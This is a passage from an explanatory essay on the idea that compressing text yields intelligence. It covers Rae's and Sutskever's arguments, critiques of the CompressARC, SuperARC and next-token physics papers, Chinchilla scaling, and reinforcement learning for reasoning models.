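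The reported errors are 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for a straight line. These errors appear to be in different units, one in the logarithm of the score and the other in the score itself, so it is less certain that the relationship is logarithmic than that it exists. The relationship was weaker for single tasks and for the database language SQL than for the whole collection.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression*, measured a different kind of compression, inside the model. A model's internal representation of a text keeps some information about the text so far and some about what comes next. Ideally, it would keep only the information about the past that helps predict what comes next. The information bottleneck bound is the most information a representation can carry about what comes next, given how much it keeps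 about the past. They found that pretraining brings models close to this bound. Across model families, how close a model came to the bound and what information it retained predicted its scores on a wide range of benchmarks.

This result links ability to what a model forgets, whereas the Hutter Prize's organisers hold that lossless compression implies AI and lossy compression doesn't. Conklin thinks that a lossless format only memorises, and that discarding detail forces a system to form abstractions. Both views can hold in Rae's scheme, where the weights are lossy but the message is lossless. But the study by Conklin and colleagues, like the one by Huang and colleagues, compares different models, which makes it hard to establish causes.

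### Ability without training data

In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Isaac Liao and Albert Gu tested more directly whether minimising description length produces any ability by itself, by taking away the training data. Their system, CompressARC, attempts puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, such as "shrink the big object and give it the colour of the scattered dots", and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

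CompressARC starts each puzzle with a new random network of only 76,000 parameters and proceeds as follows:

1. The network turns random numbers into a guess at every grid in the puzzle, including the missing answer.
2. The system estimates how many bits it would take to specify the random numbers, plus how many it would take to correct the network's mistakes on the grids it can see. The missing answer adds nothing to this total, so the network can fill it in freely.
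3. It adjusts the network and the distribution of the random numbers to reduce the total, and repeats this 2,000 times, which takes about 20 minutes.
4. It submits two of the network's guesses at the missing grid.

The hope is that the shortest description of the visible grids contains the rule, which then fills in the answer. In one puzzle, the solver must colour boxes according to whether they are at the top, bottom, left or right. After training, the information in CompressARC's input consisted of the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching directions to colours, which is close to how a person would state the rule.

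CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the easier training puzzles. An ordinary image network that also trained on only one puzzle at a time solved 0.75%. A system can therefore solve some abstract puzzles without having seen any others, which supports the link between short descriptions and generalisation.

CompressARC's results don't show that compression alone is enough to solve these puzzles, because Liao and Gu built a good deal of knowledge about the puzzles into the network. They designed it specifically for these puzzles, using the training puzzles as a guide. It treats colours as interchangeable and has built-in operations such as shifting a grid by one pixel. The ordinary image network lacked both this design and the compression objective, so the gap between 0.75% and 20% doesn't isolate the effect of compression.

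The total that CompressARC minimises also leaves out the network's weights. At 16 bits each, they would take 1.2 million bits, while a 30-by-30 grid in ten colours takes about 3,000 bits to write out. A receiver could not rebuild these weights by decoding earlier data, the way Rae's receiver does, because CompressARC trains on the whole puzzle at once.

CompressARC failed on four-fifths of the evaluation puzzles. For example, it could continue a pattern over a short distance but not a long one. A program that searches through hand-written rules, also without training data, had solved 40% of a different set of ARC puzzles. OpenAI's o3 model, trained on internet-scale data, had scored 87.5% on another set in 2024.

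Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), in *SuperARC*, approached the question from the other side and asked language models to compress. They gave each model 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that reproduces each one. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

Here ρ₁ is the share of sequences for which the model found a real formula, ρ₂ the share for which it only listed the positions of the ones, and ρ₃ the share for which it printed the sequence. Each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for simpler answers. GPT-4.5 had the best score of any language model, 0.042 out of 1, and got it entirely by listing positions. Newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, scored zero.

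Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models match statistical patterns and don't find the short programs behind them. The zero scores are hard to trust, though, because they mean that GPT-5.2 got all 100 sequences wrong, when it could have scored a few points by printing each one, as several older models did. It seems more likely that the newer models tried to write real formulas and made mistakes, or that the prompts or marking were faulty, than that they couldn't copy a short string of digits.

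The scoring is also debatable. Printing a short sequence that has no pattern is close to the best compression possible, yet it gets at most a hundredth of the marks. Only the researchers' own method got a perfect score. They say it excels "by design", and it also supplies the measure of complexity. Language models did much better on sequences of whole numbers, but the researchers attributed this to memorization and excluded those sequences from the main ranking.

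The researchers note that scores fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 while results on ordinary benchmarks improved, and they interpret the drop as a decline in basic reasoning. The drop could equally mean that writing the shortest formula for a string of bits is a narrow skill, which a model can lack even if it predicts text very well.

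## How the talk was received and where it stands in the scaling debate

### Responses to the talk

The fullest early response to Rae's talk was in Chinese. Zhang Junlin, a machine learning researcher, watched the talk around March 2023 and later wrote a long essay on why predicting the next token could produce intelligence. Zhang used the phrase "compression is intelligence" and moved the talk's thought experiment to a sender on Earth and a receiver on Mars. The essay presented this idea as central to OpenAI's models, but Zhang had inferred that from public talks. Zhang at first thought the idea was new, then found that it had motivated the Hutter Prize.

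Zhang accepted most of the argument, apart from a reservation about the word "lossless", but thought it left out what a model learns by compressing text. In the essay, Zhang answered this partly with research on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Its middle layers carry the first date forward and its later layers do the comparison, and in one of those later layers ten neurons are roughly enough. So at least some of what looks like word statistics is the model applying a rule. Zhang also conjectured that a prompt activates many such circuits at once and that the model answers correctly if the right one determines the output, but called this unverified.

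Popular accounts followed. The one by 泡芙的元宇宙 grew out of a class at a women's coding camp, where many of the students hadn't understood the idea. It concludes that generalisation, not piling up parameters, is intelligence. It also calls reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, the core algorithm of ChatGPT, but doesn't discuss how that fits a theory about predicting text.

Some English-language papers cite the talk as background, as *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* does. An, Song and Li (2024), in *Physics in Next-token Prediction*, built a formal theory on it. The three researchers, from the Chinese company China Telecom, start from Rae's picture of sending a dataset token by token. Training reduces the cost of sending it, and they ask where the saved bits have gone. Their answer is that physics conserves information, so the bits must have moved into the model:

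ηN = D(H − L)

Here N is the model's size in bits, D is the number of training tokens, H is the code length per token before learning and L is the average loss. The remaining quantity, η, is the fraction of the model's storage that holds useful information, so it can't exceed 1.

But saved bits aren't the same as stored bits. If a billion letters alternate between a and b, a model that learns the rule saves about a billion bits compared with guessing, but the rule takes only a few bits to store. The formula also fails on LLaMA. An and colleagues put H at about 10, and LLaMA's average loss was about 1.5. Over 1.4 trillion tokens, the saving is about 17 trillion bits, while the largest model's weights hold about 1 trillion. That makes η about 16.

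An and colleagues ran no new experiments. They checked the formula against OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, which imply that data should grow as the 0.8 power of model size, rather than in proportion to it as the formula requires. They attributed the difference to "observational errors". But a model 1,000 times as large would need about 250 times the data under OpenAI's laws and 1,000 times under the formula.

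They also derive a minimum energy for training from Landauer's principle that erasing a bit takes at least k_B·T·ln 2 of energy, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. For LLaMA, this minimum is less than a ten-millionth of a joule at room temperature. The actual training run, at around 400 watts per chip, used over a trillion joules, so the limit is too far below actual energy use to guide engineering.

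### Sutskever's version of the argument

In August 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a talk on compression at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Carpenter's *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley* called it "adversarial" and the only talk of the workshop to leave people standing. Sutskever said he couldn't discuss language models, so he spent the hour on probability, compression and Kolmogorov complexity. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* also reports that he chose the topic after ruling out research he wasn't free to present.

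Sutskever and Rae worked at the same company and made similar arguments within six months, which lends some support to Zhang's guess about OpenAI but doesn't show that either man influenced the other. According to a set of notes on the Berkeley talk, titled *Ilya Sutskever*, results at OpenAI from around 2016 had shaped Sutskever's thinking.

Sutskever began by asking why training a model to predict web pages should help it do something else, such as judge whether a film review is favourable. In supervised learning, where every example comes with the right answer, a theorem shows that if a model does well on enough training examples, it will also do well on new ones from the same source. Pretraining has no such theorem.

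Suppose X is a large collection of web pages and Y is a set of labelled film reviews. Compressed separately, X takes up 1,000 megabytes and Y takes up 10, but a good compressor fits both into 1,004. It must have used patterns in X to shorten Y, which now adds only 4 megabytes. The 6 megabytes saved measure how much the two have in common.

The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that prints Y when it can consult X. Sutskever wrote the length of this program as K(Y|X) and compared it with any practical compressor C:

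K(Y|X) < |C(Y|X)| + K(C) + O(1)

The first term on the right is the size of Y after C has compressed it with the help of X. The second is the length of the shortest program for C, and the last is a constant. The inequality holds because the ideal compressor could always run C. Anyone who had the ideal compressor could, in Sutskever's phrase, "sleep soundly at night", because nobody could get much more out of X than it does.

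A model can't easily take the whole Web as an input, but it doesn't need to. By a standard result,

K(X, Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X) + O(log n)

where n is the length of the data. Compressing everything together therefore costs about as much as compressing X first and then Y with its help. Putting all the data in one pile and training a network to predict it is an approximation to this.

Rae's argument concerned the code length of one body of text, which anyone can read from a loss chart. His formula doesn't cover the step from that text to a different task, which Sutskever's argument addressed. But nobody can compute Sutskever's ideal compressor, and it is guaranteed only to extract whatever help the text contains for the other task, which is none if the text is random noise.

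Sutskever treated neural networks as a stand-in for the ideal compressor. He described training as a search through the programs that a network's weights can express, and suggested that larger networks come closer to the ideal. In his view, new network designs seldom help much because the old design can usually imitate the new one, unless a limit such as a small fixed memory prevents it. He conceded that training is a weak search. It depends on the order of the data, because features that a network learns early tend to persist. He called the analogy "very clearly not universally applicable".

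For evidence outside language, Sutskever turned to iGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that predicts images one pixel at a time. As its predictions improved, so did the accuracy of a linear classifier that used the network's activations to identify what an image showed. A linear classifier only adds up weighted activations, so the network must already have laid out the information in a convenient form. Sutskever admitted that compression doesn't explain why it does so, since a network could predict just as well with the same information scrambled.

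He offered a guess about why some models do better than others. BERT, an older language model, fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, so nearby words are usually enough. A model that uses only the preceding text sometimes has to work out the broader context.

Slides from Tsinghua University recommend Sutskever's talk to students. The wider thesis still has defenders. In *Understanding as compressed representation*, de Freitas (2026) argued that next-token prediction forces a model to build compressed representations of the structure behind a text, and that Sutskever is right to call this understanding.

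### Is compression the goal?

Yi Ma, a computer scientist known for work on learned representations, disagrees with that emphasis. As Backlist's *Yi Ma* summarizes his view, compression is a means of reducing uncertainty, not the goal of intelligence, and a representation is good if it preserves the structure of the data's distribution. This objection is relevant to the gap Sutskever left. If two networks have the same loss but only one stores its knowledge in a usable form, comparing their code lengths won't reveal the difference.

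A defender of Rae can accept most of this. Rae claimed that pursuing compression produces general abilities, and that can be true even if compression is only a means. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* explains why in reply to people who call language models mere next-token predictors. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person adding up a bill isn't thinking about either. In the same way, the objective that shaped a network needn't describe what the network does. For example, Anthropic researchers found that their model Claude predicts the end of a line of text by tracking its position on helix-shaped curves in six dimensions and rotating them to compare lengths.

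This is an answer to the objection that a system trained to predict can't do anything deeper, but not to Ma's point about which of two equally good predictors is better.

An agent also needs a goal and a way of choosing actions, which AIXI adds to its predictor. The course notes *Timelines discussion Universal Induction and AIXI* suggest that DeepMind arguably bet on the same combination early on.

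### What follows for scaling

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern's 2020 essay about GPT-3, argued that networks become more general as they are trained with more data and computing power. Rae's thesis supplies a reason for this, because larger models trained on more text reach a lower loss. But under his thesis, a lower loss is progress whether it comes from more parameters, more text or a better training method.

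Rae's own work at DeepMind is a good example. According to AI Engineer, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with about the same training compute. The Chinchilla formula shows how, using its published exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens:

| Model | Training tokens | Floor | Added by limited size | Added by limited data | Predicted loss |
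|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's extra training text more than made up for its smaller size. Similar improvements have continued. daily.dev's *Introducing Muse Spark* reports that Meta's Muse Spark matches the company's earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the pretraining compute.

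The abstract of Rae's 2023 talk mentions "persistent limitations" on the path to optimal compression, but Fu's notice doesn't list them. At least two follow from the argument. One is the amount of computation needed to compress everything. The iGPT work used images as small as 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 pixels. A one-megapixel photograph has about 250 times as many, and a model that predicted them one by one would use much of its computation to predict grain and noise that no task requires.

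Some useful knowledge may also not be in any recording. A program can become better at Go than any human by playing against itself, and the games it learns from don't exist until it plays them. Compressing every recorded human game would teach it how people play, which isn't the same as learning to play better than they do. Much of the AI progress since 2024 has come from training programs on data they generate themselves.

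### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Rae was central to that change. In *Thinking Deeper in Gemini*, Rae (2025) described progress in AI as a series of bottlenecks that researchers found and removed, beginning with Shannon's hand-calculated word statistics in 1948. The bottleneck of 2024 was that models answered immediately, using a fixed amount of computation before starting an answer, however hard the question was. A larger model uses more computation, but a user with a hard problem might want a thousand or a million times as much.

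Google's solution was to have Gemini write additional text before it answers. Each token adds a round of computation, and the model can learn how many rounds a problem needs. Google trains the model to do this by reinforcement learning after pretraining, with a reward that depends on whether it succeeds at a task. In an early run, a model working on a number puzzle proposed a formula, tested it, rejected it and tried another approach. Rae said the team was "truly blown away" because they hadn't known how much of this structure they would have to build in.

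None of this directly lowers the loss on anybody's text. The mathematics is closer to pretraining than one might expect, though. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes the answer y, and let r(y) be 1 if y is correct and 0 if it isn't. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, training adjusts the weights in the direction

E[r(y) ∇ log p(y)]

where E is the average over the model's own attempts, and ∇ log p(y) is the change in the weights that would make y more likely. This is the same adjustment as next-token training on the attempts that turned out to be correct. The difference is in where the text comes from. Rae's transmission argument needs a fixed dataset, and here the data changes as the model does. A model could get its loss on its own writing close to zero by repeating one word forever, so it is the checking of answers that makes this training useful.

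Reinforcement learning also changes the training objective. In the earlier example of a worked maths solution, learning to get the answer right saved only 9 bits out of 2,400, but a reward for correct answers depends entirely on getting it right.

DeepSeek's R1 model showed how far this can go. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* describes its method as "guess & check", perhaps the simplest possible approach, and notes that a "distilled" version with 7 billion parameters beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on several hard maths benchmarks. That small model is very unlikely to compress web pages better than GPT-4o, so its lead in maths can't have come from compressing general text better. Distillation here means that it learned from R1's written solutions by ordinary next-token prediction. It therefore still learned by compression, but the text it compressed existed only because reinforcement learning had produced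 it.

Huang and colleagues left out models with this sort of further training, so their near-perfect correlation says nothing about how today's reasoning models compare.

The new training seems to build on pretraining rather than replace it, because it works by guess and check and needs some correct guesses to learn from. In a hundred attempts, a model that solves a problem once in ten tries will succeed about ten times, while one that solves it once in a million tries will almost certainly never succeed. In *Scaling "Thinking"*, an April 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, the host, Nathan Labenz, recalled that DeepSeek had been unable to get reinforcement learning to work on smaller models. Rae found that believable, though his explanation was mainly that a great many details have to be right at once.

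Rae also told The Cognitive Revolution there had been no single breakthrough. He said Google had been using rewards for correct answers in Gemini for at least a year, and results had risen smoothly until they crossed a threshold that outsiders noticed. He credited Gemini 2.5 Pro to the pretraining, thinking and post-training teams together. In the later talk he said the methods "stack" and their effects roughly multiply.

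His figures from the USA Mathematical Olympiad give some idea of how large the gains were. In January 2025 the best model's performance was negligible. Within months, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about the 50th percentile of human participants, and the 65th with Deep Think, a mode that follows several long lines of reasoning in parallel. The underlying model was also improving, so these gains can't be divided neatly between pretraining and reasoning. Latent Space's *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore* (2026) describes a shift in priorities at Google DeepMind from research on network design to reasoning driven by reinforcement learning, during which Yi Tay's team grew from a dozen researchers to more than 300.

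Even so, reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to train a model. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information about an answer that may be thousands of tokens long, while pretraining provides a training signal at every token. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls reinforcement learning terrible but says everything else is much worse.

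Rae hasn't withdrawn the 2023 thesis, but his emphasis has changed. His 2025 talk is also about the path to AGI, but he mentions compression only to describe how older networks stored the past. He ended with Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who is said to have invented a great deal of mathematics by thinking about the contents of a single textbook. Rae wants models that can do the same, using millions of tokens of thought on a small amount of data.

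The theory of compression is incomplete here because Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program but not how long it takes to run. A short program can list every theorem that follows from a set of axioms, so by this measure Ramanujan's theorems added almost nothing to the textbook. Likewise, the rules of Go fit on a page and in principle determine the best move in every position. Ramanujan did the work of finding the theorems worth having, and a model's thinking stage is an attempt to do that kind of work through computation.
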